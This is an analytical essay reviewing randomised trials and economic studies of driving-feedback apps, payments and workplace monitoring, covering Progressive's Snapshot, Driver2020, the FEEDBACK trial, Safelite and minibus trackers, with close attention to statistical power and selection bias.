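Feedback alone reduced handheld phone use by 22 seconds per hour of driving, and the $50 alone reduced it by 18, but both reductions could be due to chance. Feedback and the $50 together reduced it by 38 seconds, or 15%, which was statistically significant. Feedback with the weekly payments reduced it by 56 seconds, or 21%. When the payments were doubled, the reduction was 42 seconds.

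Delgado and colleagues conclude that neither feedback nor a delayed payment alone changed how drivers behaved. But each may have had a small effect, since their separate estimated effects add up to 40 seconds, almost exactly the effect of the combination. The trial was too small to detect such effects because the researchers had planned it to find reductions of about 72 seconds. The effect of the combination did not differ significantly from that of either part alone.

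The Australian trial has the same problem, with far fewer drivers. Compared with the control group, feedback plus money improved a combined driving score by 2.6 points, while feedback alone produced no significant improvement. This doesn't show that the money made the difference, because that would require a difference between the two groups that received feedback. With 174 people in three groups, the trial could easily miss a useful effect of feedback. The standard group in Pennsylvania also improved by 2.6 points, but the two trials used different scores, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

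Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues put the incentive at around A$150 off a year's car insurance in *Giving Australians 'smart' incentives to drive safe* (2023). They report that speeding, harsh braking and harsh acceleration all fell, but do not mention that chance could explain each of these falls. The protocol of the *FEEDBACK trial* describes a much larger trial they are now running, with crashes as the main outcome. They had not yet published that trial's results in January 2025, when the Shire of Goomalling, a local council in Western Australia, posted *FEEDBACK Trial* (2025).

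The amount of money seems to matter little. In the Snapshot trial, doubling the weekly payment didn't improve the result, and the most successful version cost an average of $26 per person. In Pennsylvania, drivers with feedback earned on average only $2.67 more than the control group would have earned for its driving, so their behaviour changed for about 22 cents a week. Even so, 67% of them rated the chance to earn money as very or extremely helpful, compared with 54% for the weekly scores and 49% for the tips. They may not have realised how little their improvement was worth, or the prospect of any payment may have kept them interested in the scores. Jin's study of ride-hailing drivers, which used a single text message, also suggests that attention matters more than the sum at stake.

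The effect of payment timing is harder to judge. In Penn Medicine's account, Ebert argues that small weekly payments can motivate drivers far better than one large payment at the end of the programme. Weekly payments produced the largest fall in the Snapshot trial, but the difference from a single final payment could easily have been due to chance. The weekly version also differed in several other ways, such as including a running total of the money lost. Stevenson and Mortimer write that taking money away for bad driving works better than paying the same amount for good driving. The Snapshot results are consistent with that claim but don't confirm it.

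Payment also gives drivers a reason to cheat. The Snapshot app guesses whether its user is driving or riding as a passenger, and customers can correct it, so a driver could have relabelled a trip full of texting as a passenger trip. When the researchers repeated their analysis with the app's original guesses, the same three combinations still reduced phone use. The Pennsylvania drivers could change these labels too.

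### Drivers change what the feedback is about

In the Snapshot trial, drivers used their phones less but didn't brake or accelerate hard any less often. Drivers in the Pennsylvania trial improved their speed, braking and acceleration but not their phone use. Both groups drove with apps that recorded all of these behaviours, and what they changed depended on what the messages told them they were doing badly. A driving score doesn't seem to make people more careful in general, so a programme may do nothing about a danger that it leaves out of the score or scores leniently.

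The standard a message sets may also matter. Progressive's notification told heavy phone users that most similar customers used their phones less, whereas the Pennsylvania score indicated that they were doing well. But the heaviest quarter of phone users in the Snapshot trial didn't improve, perhaps because getting below the average looked impossible. Phone use fell most among people in the next quarter, who were closer to the average. These were exploratory comparisons of small groups, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

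After the messages and payments ended, no group in the Snapshot trial still used the phone significantly less than the control group. But a later trial by the same researchers, published in PNAS in 2024, found reductions in phone use that lasted after the programme ended.

Feedback can also make driving worse. In New South Wales, 17% of participants found the real-time feedback distracting. Drivers with the device were slower than the control group in towns but faster on freeways and rural roads, where crashes at speed do more harm. The device measured the car's true speed, while speedometers usually read a little high. A driver who kept the needle at the limit was therefore travelling below it, and could speed up before the device's light came on. The State Insurance Regulatory Authority suggested setting future devices to match the speedometer.

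## When few people use the programme

Participants in the feedback trials had already agreed to let an app or a device record their driving. A government that offers an app to every new driver will also reach people who never open it. Driver2020, the British trial that found no detectable effect on collisions from telematics or four other measures, made a similar offer to young drivers, but so few of them used the app that the trial can show very little about whether the app works.

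### What the researchers offered

The trial grew out of the 2015 review by Tong and colleagues for the British government, which found no studies that directly measured the effect of telematics on young drivers' accident rates. The nearest evidence came from studies of company fleets, which reported reductions of zero to 30%, often over short periods and with poor information about how much people drove. The Department for Transport then commissioned a broader study of several measures, according to its *Telematics research* (2015). The results came out in November 2025 as the department's *Driver 2020 evaluation*.

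*Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) reports on the part of a trial that tested telematics among drivers aged 17 to 24 who had passed their test in the previous four weeks. Most joined after an email from the agency that runs driving tests. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group was invited to install a telematics app, another was invited to use a website where they and a parent or other mentor could agree limits on night driving and passengers, and the control group got neither invitation. Drivers were free to ignore the invitations.

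The app gave each week's driving a score out of 10, based mainly on speed, braking and time of day, and a red, amber or green rating. A green week earned a small treat such as a coffee voucher. Drivers also had a monthly ticket for a draw to win free car insurance, and lost the ticket if they had two red weeks. The researchers kept these rewards small so that a national scheme could afford to match them.

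Researchers can't identify individual drivers in Britain's official casualty records, so participants reported their own collisions three, six and twelve months after passing the test. The analysis covers the 2,234 drivers in the telematics group and 2,258 in the control group who answered every survey, apart from a few who never drove. Over the year, the telematics group reported 497 collisions and the control group 493, or 0.038 and 0.039 per 1,000 miles respectively. *Driver2020*, the project's summary report (Helman and Weekley, 2024), gives 0.041 for the telematics group, but this is probably a mistake, since that is the mentoring group's rate in the full report.

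### How many drivers used the app

| What drivers did with the offer of the app | Drivers | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered with the company running it | 635 | 15% |
| Registered but didn't download it | 515 | 12% |
| Downloaded it but recorded no journeys | 2,341 | 56% |
| Recorded less than 10 miles | 379 | 9% |
| Recorded more than 10 miles | 310 | 7% |

Only 16% of the telematics group used the app, even though the researchers counted anyone who recorded a journey as a user. More than half of these users recorded less than 10 miles, in a year when the average participant drove nearly 6,000. The app still had the highest uptake of the five measures, followed by online hazard perception training (11%), a safety course (5%), the mentoring website (4%) and a logbook of driving practice (3%).

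Most people who downloaded the app never recorded a journey. Drivers first had to pair it with the car's Bluetooth or order a free device for the windscreen, and many may have given up at that step. The company sent two reminders in the first two weeks and then stopped. In a third *Driver2020* report, Hitchings, Holcombe and colleagues (2024) describe interviews with participants about all five measures. Some non-users hadn't known the benefits or weren't convinced of them. Participants also complained of technical problems and wanted more reminders.

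Dislike of monitoring can't be the whole explanation, because 36% of drivers in both the telematics and control groups had a telematics insurance policy at the end of the year. Over twice as many people accepted monitoring from an insurer as used the free app, presumably because the insurer could cut a large bill, while the app's reward was coffee. The trial therefore tested the effect of offering one more app to young drivers, many of whom already had an insurer scoring their driving, even in the control group.

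### What the trial could detect

Weekley and colleagues planned for at least 2,036 drivers in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 12% in the share of drivers who had a collision. They exceeded the target, but a fall of a fifth across the whole group is a lot to expect when most of the group never used the app.

Their statistical model adjusts for mileage, age, gender and the effects of the pandemic, which began during the trial. It puts the effect of the offer at 0.005 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.077. In ordinary terms, the telematics group had about 0.5% more collisions than the control group, with a 95% interval from 14% fewer to 17% more. The smallest fall that a trial with this precision would detect 80% of the time is

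$$1 - e^{-2.8 \times 0.077} \approx 19\%$$

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

App users made up 22% of the telematics drivers analysed (489 of 2,234), more than their 16% share of the whole group, because they were more likely to answer every survey. If the app prevented 30% of their collisions, the reduction Jin and Vasserman estimated for insurance customers under full monitoring, the group's total would fall by about 7% (22% of 30%), assuming users would otherwise have crashed as often as everyone else. The trial would usually miss a fall that small. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 22,000 drivers in each group, ten times as many as the trial had. If everyone had used the app, fewer than 1,000 in each group would have been enough.

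At the uptake it had, the trial was likely to detect a benefit only if the app prevented nearly nine in ten of its users' collisions. Dividing the interval for the offer's effect by uptake gives the range of effects on users that the data allow, from 62% fewer collisions to 77% more. Even this range assumes that everyone who recorded a journey used the app enough to benefit. If only those who recorded more than 10 miles could benefit, preventing 30% of their collisions would lower the group's total by about 3%.

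Helman and Weekley similarly compare the app to a medicine that always works but that only 1% of patients take. They conclude that a voluntary offer like this one is unlikely to produce a measurable reduction in collisions. This is fair, but a reduction too small for a trial of this size to measure can still be worth having. A 7% fall would mean about 15 fewer collisions a year for every 1,000 drivers offered the app, which might justify the expense if the app is cheap.

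Driver2020 is good evidence that emailing new drivers an app, with a coffee voucher as the reward, won't cut their collisions by a fifth. It provides almost no evidence about Aviva's proposal to make telematics compulsory for new drivers, because compulsion would remove the problem of low uptake. Feedback may work at this age if drivers receive it, since the young volunteers in the State Insurance Regulatory Authority's trial braked and sped less.

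### Why users rated their own driving as riskier

Too few drivers used the app for a reliable analysis of their collisions alone. Weekley and colleagues therefore compared users with control drivers on surrogate measures from the surveys, such as near misses, speeding and driving style. Most showed no difference. In the second half of the year, users drove slightly less of their mileage in the dark (36%, against 38% for control drivers). But they rated their own driving as a little more inattentive, careless, irresponsible and risky than control drivers rated theirs.

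The researchers suggest that the app may have made people drive slightly worse, or that its feedback made them more honest about how they already drove. Something similar may have happened in an earlier British study of over 4,000 new drivers, which Weekley and colleagues describe. Drivers with telematics insurance reported 50% more collisions in their first six months than others of the same age and mileage. People with a black box in the car may remember their collisions better, or riskier drivers may be more likely to choose telematics. If monitoring does improve memory for collisions, trials that rely on drivers' own reports could understate a real benefit.

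Neither of the researchers' explanations for the driving-style result fits the timing very well. Participants rated their driving style soon after passing the test and again at three, six and twelve months, and the gap between users and control drivers didn't detectably change. If the app had caused the gap, the gap should have started near zero and grown. A gap present from the start is more likely to come from selection. People who worry about their driving, or are frank about its faults, may be more willing to try an app that scores it. The timing isn't conclusive, because some drivers may have installed the app before answering the first survey. The gap was also tiny, and the researchers compared the two groups on about a dozen measures, so one false positive would not be surprising.

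Helman and Weekley propose testing the honesty explanation by checking whether users who got worse feedback from the app rate themselves as riskier. This test couldn't settle the question, because careless drivers would get worse feedback and might rate themselves as riskier even if the app had no influence on their answers.

### How selection gets back in

Despite the lottery, users of the app weren't comparable to the control group, because that group also contains people who would have ignored the app. Users were younger than non-users, more often women and more often in full-time education. To correct for this, Weekley and colleagues matched each user with four randomly chosen control drivers of the same age, gender and education status.

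Users still differed from the matched control drivers in at least one way. They were more likely to answer all four surveys (71% against 60%). Using the app probably didn't cause this difference, because the telematics group as a whole answered slightly less often than the control group (54% against 57%). It seems more likely that people who bother to set up an app also bother to fill in surveys.

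The usual background facts can miss differences between people who use a programme and people who don't. The researchers found no differences between users and non-users of the mentoring website in age, gender, education or personality, so they compared the users with the whole control group. But 89% of the users answered every survey, against 55% of the non-users. People who are more diligent about surveys may well drive more carefully too. If so, comparing users with the control group would make the website look useful even if it did nothing.

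Driver2020's hazard perception training raises the same doubt. Learners who completed at least one module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, against 1.37 in the control group. Helman and Weekley take this as a sign that the training improved learners' skill. But learners who do optional coursework probably also revise more for the test.

### Does using an app more make people drive better?

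App makers and insurers can make a stronger-sounding claim by comparing regular users with occasional ones, as the industry study that Ebert and colleagues cite did. But regular users might improve more even if the app did nothing, because people choose how often to open it, and they may choose partly because of how their driving is going.

Suppose 100 new drivers install an app that has no effect on anyone. Over the next few months, 50 of them improve through practice and 50 don't. People enjoy watching a score go up, so 40 of the 50 who improve keep opening the app, while only 10 of the others do. As a result, 80% of the regular users have improved, compared with 20% of those who lost interest. The company could truthfully report that regular users were four times as likely to improve.

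Comparing drivers with their own earlier records doesn't show whether using the app improved their driving, because improvement itself keeps people interested. Counting only how often people opened the app in the first week, before their scores had time to change, would remove that feedback loop. But the people who opened it most would still be those who joined most determined to improve, and they might have improved without the app.

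An insurer could test whether checking scores improves driving, because its app can record trips whether or not the customer opens it. It could send a randomly chosen half of its customers a weekly prompt to look at their scores, send the other half nothing, and compare the driving of everyone in both halves, including those who ignored the prompts. If the prompts raised the share of regular users from 20% to 40% without changing the average score, the link between engagement and improvement would probably come from the kind of people who engage. Driver2020 didn't allow a similar comparison, because the company sent the same two reminders to everyone who hadn't paired the app.

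If driving improved, the insurer would still need to find out whether the app or the reminder was responsible. A single text message reduced phone use among the ride-hailing drivers in Jin's study, so a customer who gets a weekly prompt about safe driving might slow down without ever opening the app. To check, the insurer could send a third group equally frequent messages about road safety that don't mention the app or the score.

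## Whether safer driving lasts and prevents crashes

Better driving during a trial protects people only while it lasts, and only if it leads to fewer crashes. The evidence on whether it lasts seems to conflict. Jin and Vasserman found that insurance claims rose once the monitoring device came off, whereas drivers in the Pennsylvania trial kept their higher safety scores for six weeks after the messages and payments ended. Some of the same researchers had already run a trial designed to produce a lasting change in phone use.

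### Turning phone use into a game

In the trial by Delgado and colleagues with Progressive's Snapshot customers, the reduction in phone use disappeared once the messages and payments ended, and the heaviest phone users never improved. The researchers suspected that the targets had been too hard for these drivers and that seven weeks was too short to form a habit. In earlier research, people took 66 days on average to form simple habits, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, with a range of 18 to 254 days.

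The follow-up trial therefore lasted ten weeks, and the researchers gave some of the drivers personal weekly goals. Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, report on 1,653 Snapshot customers who handled their phones for at least two minutes per hour of driving. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups, each of which got something more than the one before:

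- information about the risks of handheld phone use (the control group);
- a free phone mount for the car;
- a request to commit to a weekly goal, with tips for hands-free use;
- a points game and a weekly leaderboard;
- prize money.

*Comparative Effectiveness of Alternative Smartphone-Based Nudges to Reduce Cellphone Use While Driving* (Ebert, Xiong and colleagues) describes the game in more detail. Drivers started with 100 points, gained 10 in a week when they met their goal and lost 10 if they slipped back. The leaderboard ranked them against up to nine others who had started with similar phone use. In the group with prizes, everyone who reached the top level split $2,000, or $15.63 each, and the weekly leader of each leaderboard won $5.

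Compared with the control group, handheld phone use fell by 20.5% among drivers who played the game and by 27.6% among those who could also win money. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance. The mount alone had no detectable effect, although the share of drivers who said they had one installed rose from 33% to 89% in the groups that received it.

After the ten weeks, the researchers kept recording for another 25 to 65 days, until each customer's rating period ended. *To get drivers to put down their phones, make it a game* (Otto, 2024) reports that the reduction was still 28% in the group with prizes and 16% in the group that had played only for points.

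This is good evidence that a change can outlast the game, but the drivers still had reasons to keep it up. Since the earlier trial, Progressive had started to count handheld phone use towards the price of insurance. The recruitment email told customers the most they could save by cutting it, which averaged about $60. Progressive was still recording phone use and offering the saving during the follow-up. The control group had the same incentive, but the players had spent ten weeks practising how to earn the saving.

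The safety benefit is also smaller than it looks from the percentages. Total phone use didn't differ detectably between the groups, because the players had largely switched from holding the phone to using it hands-free. The trial didn't measure crashes, and the number prevented depends on how much safer hands-free use is than holding the phone.

Ebert, Yan and colleagues ran a later trial with General Motors and 1,100 drivers, reported in *Behavioral Interventions for Increasing Seat Belt Use and Decreasing Distracted Driving*. Drivers who could win a share of $125 a week for an unbroken run of buckling up were 26% less likely to drive unbelted, and the researchers describe the increase in seat belt use as sustained. Buckling up is a single action at the start of every trip, so it is probably easier to turn into a habit than keeping a safe distance in traffic.

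### When the payments stop

A study by Mortimer and colleagues, cited in the protocol of the Australian FEEDBACK trial (Stevenson, 2023), is less encouraging. Drivers improved while they faced financial penalties for bad driving, but after the penalties ended they drove worse than they had at the start.

Bolderdijk and colleagues (2011) tested whether insurance discounts reduced speeding among young Dutch drivers. *The effects of feedback and incentive-based insurance on driving behaviours*, by Stevenson, Harris and colleagues, describes early trials of this kind, which offered up to €50 a month for keeping to the speed limit. Drivers covered a smaller share of their distance at 6% or more above the limit. But Stevenson and colleagues also cite this research as evidence that temporary incentives have a limited effect, and they doubt that insurers could afford such large rewards outside an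 experiment. They expect a discount built permanently into the policy to work better, which seems reasonable, though it would also require permanent monitoring.

*An Integrative Review on Teen Distracted Driving for Model Program Development* includes two randomised trials that favoured in-car monitoring or feedback. A benefit while the device is working doesn't show how teenagers will drive after a parent removes it. To find out, researchers would have to switch off the alerts and reports but keep recording the teenagers' driving for months.

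### Why claims rose but scores held

The four studies with the clearest follow-up differ in what stopped and what carried on:

| Study | What stopped | What carried on | What happened to the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Vasserman | Recording, beeps and the chance to earn a discount | The discount already earned | Gone within six months |
| Delgado and colleagues, phone use | Messages and payments | Recording, with no effect on price | No longer detectable |
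| Ebert and colleagues, the Pennsylvania trial | Messages and payments | Recording | Overall score held for six weeks |
| Ebert and colleagues, the phone game | Game and prizes | Recording, with an effect on price | Held for 25 to 65 days |

The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Jin and Vasserman counted claims, which customers hoping for a discount may have avoided making, while the trials counted events such as hard brakes. Drivers could also keep braking gently but crash as often as before, if their braking had little effect on their crash risk.

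The studies also followed drivers for different lengths of time. Suppose the benefit of monitoring halves every month. Over a six-week follow-up, drivers would keep nearly two thirds of it on average, so a trial would probably report that the benefit had lasted. Over six months, they would keep only about a quarter on average, so an insurer would lose most of the initial reduction in claims.

A slow decline doesn't fit the data very well, though. In the Pennsylvania trial, the standard feedback group led the control group by 2.6 points during the programme and 2.7 points in the six weeks after it, so the benefit wasn't fading. A slow decline should also have kept claims rising a little in the second period after monitoring, by about 2 per 1,000 drivers. Jin and Vasserman found no such rise, although they might have missed one that small. For timing alone to explain the difference, the improvement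 would have to last six weeks and then disappear quickly.

Safer driving more likely lasted because drivers in the trials still had the app on their phones than because they had formed habits, as Ebert and colleagues suggest. They infer that insurers can worry less about customers who drive safely only while monitored, but their drivers were still being monitored. The control group was monitored too, so the effect of monitoring should cancel out, unless being recorded matters more to people who have spent twelve weeks learning what the app counts as bad driving.

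Recording alone can't explain lasting improvements either, because Delgado and colleagues also kept recording and the reduction in phone use still disappeared. Phone use may be a harder habit to break, and in that trial it didn't affect anyone's price. The evidence supports only the claim that improvements can last for at least one or two months while recording continues. No study has shown that they last without it, and the only one that followed drivers after the device was removed suggests that they don't.

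An insurer could settle the question by randomly assigning volunteers to three groups: one that never gets a device, one that returns it after six months, and one that keeps it after that but gets no more feedback or price changes. All three would get the same discount. The insurer would then compare their claims over the following year, which can be counted without the device. A difference between the first two groups would reflect a lasting habit, and a difference between the last two would reflect the effect of continued recording.

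Such a trial would have to be large. Volunteers in Jin and Vasserman's study made about 39 claims per 1,000 drivers in six months without monitoring, and monitoring prevented 9 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting reduction of 4 claims per 1,000 drivers over six months, the insurer would need about 35,000 drivers in each group. A trial of this size is far beyond a university's budget but possible for an insurer with more than a million customers. Tracking claims for a year would reduce the number of drivers needed.

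### From fewer hard brakes to fewer crashes

Ebert and colleagues explain that hard braking predicts crashes because it is often a sign of another danger, such as following too closely, and because it can itself cause a crash if the driver behind has no time to react. They also cite research in which unsafe drivers braked hard more than four times as often as safe ones.

That comparison is between different people, so it has the same selection problem. Suppose drivers who brake hard 10 times per 100 miles crash twice as often as drivers who do so 5 times, and an insurer coaches the first group until they also brake hard only 5 times. Their crashes would halve only if everything else that made them crash more had also changed. Leaving more room in front would remove part of the extra risk, but drivers who still drive tired or read messages at the wheel would keep the risk from those habits,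 even with a better score. Drivers in the feedback trials mostly improved the habits that the messages were about, so it would be optimistic to expect their other habits to improve as well.

In the Pennsylvania researchers' final survey, 18 of the 348 drivers who had only been observed reported a crash in the previous 18 weeks, as did 54 of the 1,031 who had received feedback, or about 5.2% of each group. This is weak evidence about the effect of feedback, because with so few crashes the data are compatible with anything from 40% fewer crashes in the feedback groups to 70% more. A third of the 18 weeks also came before the feedback began.

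### Where a figure like 300,000 comes from

In Penn Medicine's account of the same trial, Ebert says the US could have 300,000 fewer crashes and 100,000 fewer injuries a year if everyone enrolled in a programme like this. That would be a 5% reduction from roughly 6 million crashes and 2 million injuries. Penn Medicine doesn't show the calculation, but the estimate must be based on the surrogate measures, because the trial found no difference in crashes.

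Ebert and colleagues cite government figures in which speeding is a factor in 8% of crashes that only damage property and 12% of those that injure someone. Drivers who received feedback sped about 12% less. If crashes involving speeding fell by the same proportion, total crashes would fall by roughly 1% to 1.5%.

The estimated benefit is larger if crash risk rises more steeply with speed. Stevenson and colleagues planned to estimate crashes in their own trial from driving data, using a published rule that the risk of a casualty crash doubles with each 5 km/h above the limit. The Pennsylvania drivers spent 4% of their time driving at least 10 mph over the limit. If all that speeding were at exactly 10 mph over, the rule would make that time about nine times as risky as the rest, and cutting it by 12% would reduce casualty crashes by about 3%.

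Neither calculation reaches 5%, so the rest would have to come from gentler braking and acceleration, and it is much less clear how many crashes a given improvement in those would prevent. The estimate also assumes that people who now refuse monitoring would respond as well as paid volunteers did, and that the benefit would last all year. About a quarter of US drivers have already enrolled, so if the 300,000 compares universal enrolment with none, monitoring may already have removed some of those crashes from the total.

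A 5% reduction across all drivers is still possible, though the Pennsylvania trial hardly tests it. Jin and Vasserman found a much larger reduction of 23% in claims, a close proxy for crashes. But their drivers were volunteers who also had a discount at stake, and their estimate includes the effect of being observed, which the Pennsylvania trial leaves out.

It is hard to tell from public crash records whether monitoring prevents crashes. Insurers introduced monitoring in different states at different times, so a study can relate fatal crashes to those dates, as Reimers and Shiller (2018) set out to do in *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort*. But in 2014 monitored policies made up less than 4% of the US market. Even if monitoring prevented 30% of those drivers' crashes, total crashes would have fallen by only about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of changes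 in weather, fuel prices and traffic. An insurer can also launch a programme in a state long before many drivers there join it, so monitoring could not plausibly explain a large fall in deaths soon after a launch.

### A trial that counts crashes

The FEEDBACK trial is meant to measure crashes directly. Stevenson describes a plan to recruit 3,610 drivers aged 18 to 20 in three Australian states, all in their first year of driving alone. An app records everyone for four weeks and shows them nothing. A randomly chosen half then receives feedback and money for 20 weeks, and the app keeps recording both groups for another four weeks after that.

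Drivers with feedback see a colour-coded score for speed, braking and acceleration. They also start with A$120 in an account and lose A$24 for each month they miss a personal target. The target gets stricter as their driving improves, so careful drivers also have something to work on. Both groups enter a weekly prize draw, which gives the control group a reason to keep the app running.

The main outcome is whether a driver has a crash that the police record during the last 24 weeks. The researchers get this from state transport departments, using licence numbers, so they don't rely on drivers to remember and report crashes honestly, which the Driver2020 trial in Britain did. They can also check the records of drivers who have deleted the app. Stevenson co-founded the company that makes the app, but the chief investigators won't know which group is which when they analyse the results.

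The trial's weak point is the large effect its researchers hope for. About 3% of young Queensland drivers at this stage have a police-reported crash in six months, and the trial was planned to detect a fall to 1.5%. Halving crashes would be a much larger effect than Jin and Vasserman estimated for insurance customers. If the true reduction is 30%, the trial has only about a one in three chance of detecting it, and would need about 4,800 drivers in each group to do so reliably. Volunteers may also have a crash rate below 3%, which would make a reduction harder to detect. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore be weak evidence that feedback doesn't prevent crashes.

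### Driving for the score

Feedback could even cause some crashes. Quintero and Benenson (2019), in *Understanding Usability and User Acceptance of Usage-Based Insurance from Users' View*, interviewed 17 people who might buy monitored insurance and one who used to have it. Some expected drivers to try a different style on every trip to see what raised the score, or to look at the feedback instead of the road.

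These were mostly fears, since only one interviewee had ever had such a policy. The researchers also read 186 posts about BonusDrive, a programme for young drivers, on a forum run by the German insurer Allianz. In 11 posts, customers described dangerous situations that arose from trying to score well. One had driven at 20 km/h on a winding federal highway, angering other drivers, and still hadn't got a good rating.

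Eleven posts don't show how common this is. People write to an insurer's forum when something has gone wrong, and most of the posts were about technical trouble such as lost trips. But a very slow car on a fast road is a good example of a danger that a score can miss, because its driver may never brake hard while the cars behind have to. An insurer that counted only its own customer's hard braking would record an improvement.

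The most common complaint, in 39 posts, was that a score seemed wrong. Quintero and Benenson recommend that insurers explain how they calculate scores and let drivers choose what feedback they get. Clear rules would stop customers from guessing that driving very slowly on a highway will raise their score. They would also make scores easier to game, so insurers that publish their rules need measures that are hard to improve without driving more safely.

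## Monitoring that employers impose

Drivers who dislike an insurer's score can delete the app and pay the standard price, but a truck driver whose employer fits a tracker has to accept it or find another job. This raises ethical questions, but it also removes a problem for researchers because, unlike the volunteers in the feedback trials, these workers don't choose to be monitored.

Sorting continues in other ways. Employers can use monitoring data to decide whom to hire and fire, or fit trackers only to the trucks of drivers they distrust, and workers who hate being watched can quit. If a firm's output per worker rises after it starts monitoring, its staff may be working harder, or it may have replaced some of them with better workers.

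### Splitting a gain between effort and turnover

In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) separated changes in behaviour from sorting at Safelite, the largest installer of car windscreens in the US. Safelite paid its installers by the hour until 1994. Over the next year and a half, it moved them to about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted, and guaranteed roughly $11 an hour to anyone who would have earned less.

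Write $P_1$ for the average output of the workforce Safelite had under piece rates, $P_0$ for what the same people would have produced on an hourly wage, and $H_0$ for the output of the earlier, hourly-paid workforce. Then

$$P_1 - H_0 = (P_1 - P_0) + (P_0 - H_0)$$

The first bracket is the behaviour effect and the second is the change in who works there. As with insurance claims, nobody can observe the middle term directly, but Safelite's computers recorded how much glass each installer fitted before and after the switch.

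In an earlier version of the paper, Lazear (1996) used 19 months of records on 3,707 installers. After allowing for the month and year, he found that output was 43% higher under piece rates (0.36 on a log scale). The published figure is 44%. When he compared each installer only with their own earlier output, the gain fell to 22% (0.20 on a log scale). The remaining 17% (1.22 × 1.17 ≈ 1.43) came mostly from having different people, though some of it may reflect the order of the switch, if Safelite moved its better installers to piece rates first.

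Departures rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month, or a fifth of the usual rate, but not among the most productive installers. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60% because people who took a lot of it left and Safelite hired people who took less. Individual installers took about as much sick leave under the new pay as before.

The 22% has the same weakness as Jin and Vasserman's insurance estimate, in that it describes the people who stayed. An installer who couldn't work any faster and quit within weeks contributes little to it. But Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, report that Shearer found a similar gain of around 20% in an experiment that changed tree planters' pay from a fixed wage to a piece rate.

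Safelite changed how it paid workers without changing what it recorded. It had set up the computer system to manage its stock and speed up installations, so the 22% is an effect of the new pay rather than of being observed. The records mattered because they made the new pay possible. Lazear and Shaw argue that firms pay by output when output is cheap to measure, and that the best workers leave firms that pay everyone the same. Cheaper monitoring should therefore encourage more sorting between firms. Some of Safelite's gain may have come at its competitors' expense, much as an insurer's profit from monitoring comes partly from attracting other insurers' safest customers.

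### Less theft from the same staff

Some gains from measurement don't depend on replacing people. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied software that searches restaurants' sales records for signs of theft by employees. Five firms installed it in 392 restaurants at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it. They argue that the timing was plausibly unrelated to anything else that affected theft or sales in a particular restaurant.

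Theft fell, productivity rose and revenue increased by about 7% in monitored restaurants, according to *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis. Some of the extra revenue could be money from sales that staff used to hide, rather than from serving more food. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to changed behaviour rather than staff turnover, and conclude that theft depends on how managers run a restaurant as well as on employees' morals.

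The difference from Safelite makes sense because any waiter can stop stealing as soon as the risk of discovery rises, while fitting an extra windscreen every other day takes skill and stamina that only some installers have.

### Which Liberian drivers the managers watched

de Rochambeau (2017), in *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, offered trucking companies in Liberia free GPS trackers for randomly chosen trucks. The trackers let a manager follow a truck on a phone or computer, which few Liberian firms could do at the time. Managers nevertheless declined the device for 35% of the trucks that the researcher had picked. The drivers had no choice, but their managers did.

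Among the drivers whom managers did monitor, average speed rose by 58%, with no increase in accidents or maintenance costs. Because 35% of the chosen trucks had no device, the average increase across all of them was probably nearer 38%. Average speed over a trip also depends on how often and how long a driver stops, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that anyone drove 58% faster on the open road.

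Higher speeds would be a failure for a road safety programme, but these managers wanted faster deliveries. Drivers in the feedback trials improved whatever behaviour the messages told them about. Employees similarly seem to change the behaviour they think their boss cares about, so the same trackers could make drivers slow down at one firm and speed up at another.

De Rochambeau found that managers put the trackers on the drivers they trusted least, and that monitoring had a harmful effect on drivers for whom the manager's decision could have gone either way. Her explanation is that some people work hard out of pride or loyalty, and that checking up on them weakens this motive. If the loss of goodwill outweighs the extra pressure, a manager does better to leave such drivers unmonitored. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a firm tracked every driver.

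This kind of sorting can make monitoring look worse than it is. For example, a hypothetical firm's trusted drivers deliver 90% of their loads on time and its other drivers deliver 60%. If the manager monitors only the second group and its figure rises to 75%, a researcher who then compares the two groups might conclude that trackers make drivers less punctual.

### Trackers in Kenyan minibuses

In Nairobi, most minibus owners hire a driver by the day. The driver owes the owner a fixed amount from the fares and keeps the rest. The owner pays for repairs but can't see how the driver treats the vehicle or how much money comes in. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, tested whether a tracker would help.

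They fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave a randomly chosen half of the owners an app that showed the data for six months. Drivers in both groups knew about the device, according to the working paper by Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), *Monitoring in Target Contracts*. The trial therefore measures what happens when the boss can read the data, not what happens when a device goes into the vehicle. Kelley, in *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth*, reports these differences between the two groups:

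| Outcome | Minibuses whose owners could see the data |
|---|---|
| Owner's profit | 13% higher, about $600 over six months |
| Driver's working day | 1.4 hours longer (9.9%) |
| Fares the driver hid from the owner | About $1 a day less (16%) |
| Repair costs | About $2 a day lower (46%) |
| Speeding, sharp braking and other unsafe events | No change |

The tracker cost $125 and paid for itself several times over. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that the job had become worth about 7% less to drivers, mainly because they now had to work harder and take more care of the vehicle. Yet 65% of drivers said afterwards that the tracker made their work easier, and many mentioned that the owner trusted them more. Drivers may value that trust in a way the model doesn't capture, or they may have wanted to be polite to the people who installed the device.

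Safety didn't improve even though the app showed owners every type of unsafe event. The published abstract says that monitored drivers took fewer risks, but the fall in repair costs seems to come from drivers avoiding bumpy alternative routes, and Kelley found no link between that and speeding or braking. Owners save money when the suspension lasts longer, but a driver who races another minibus to the next stop may collect more fares while passengers and pedestrians bear most of the risk.

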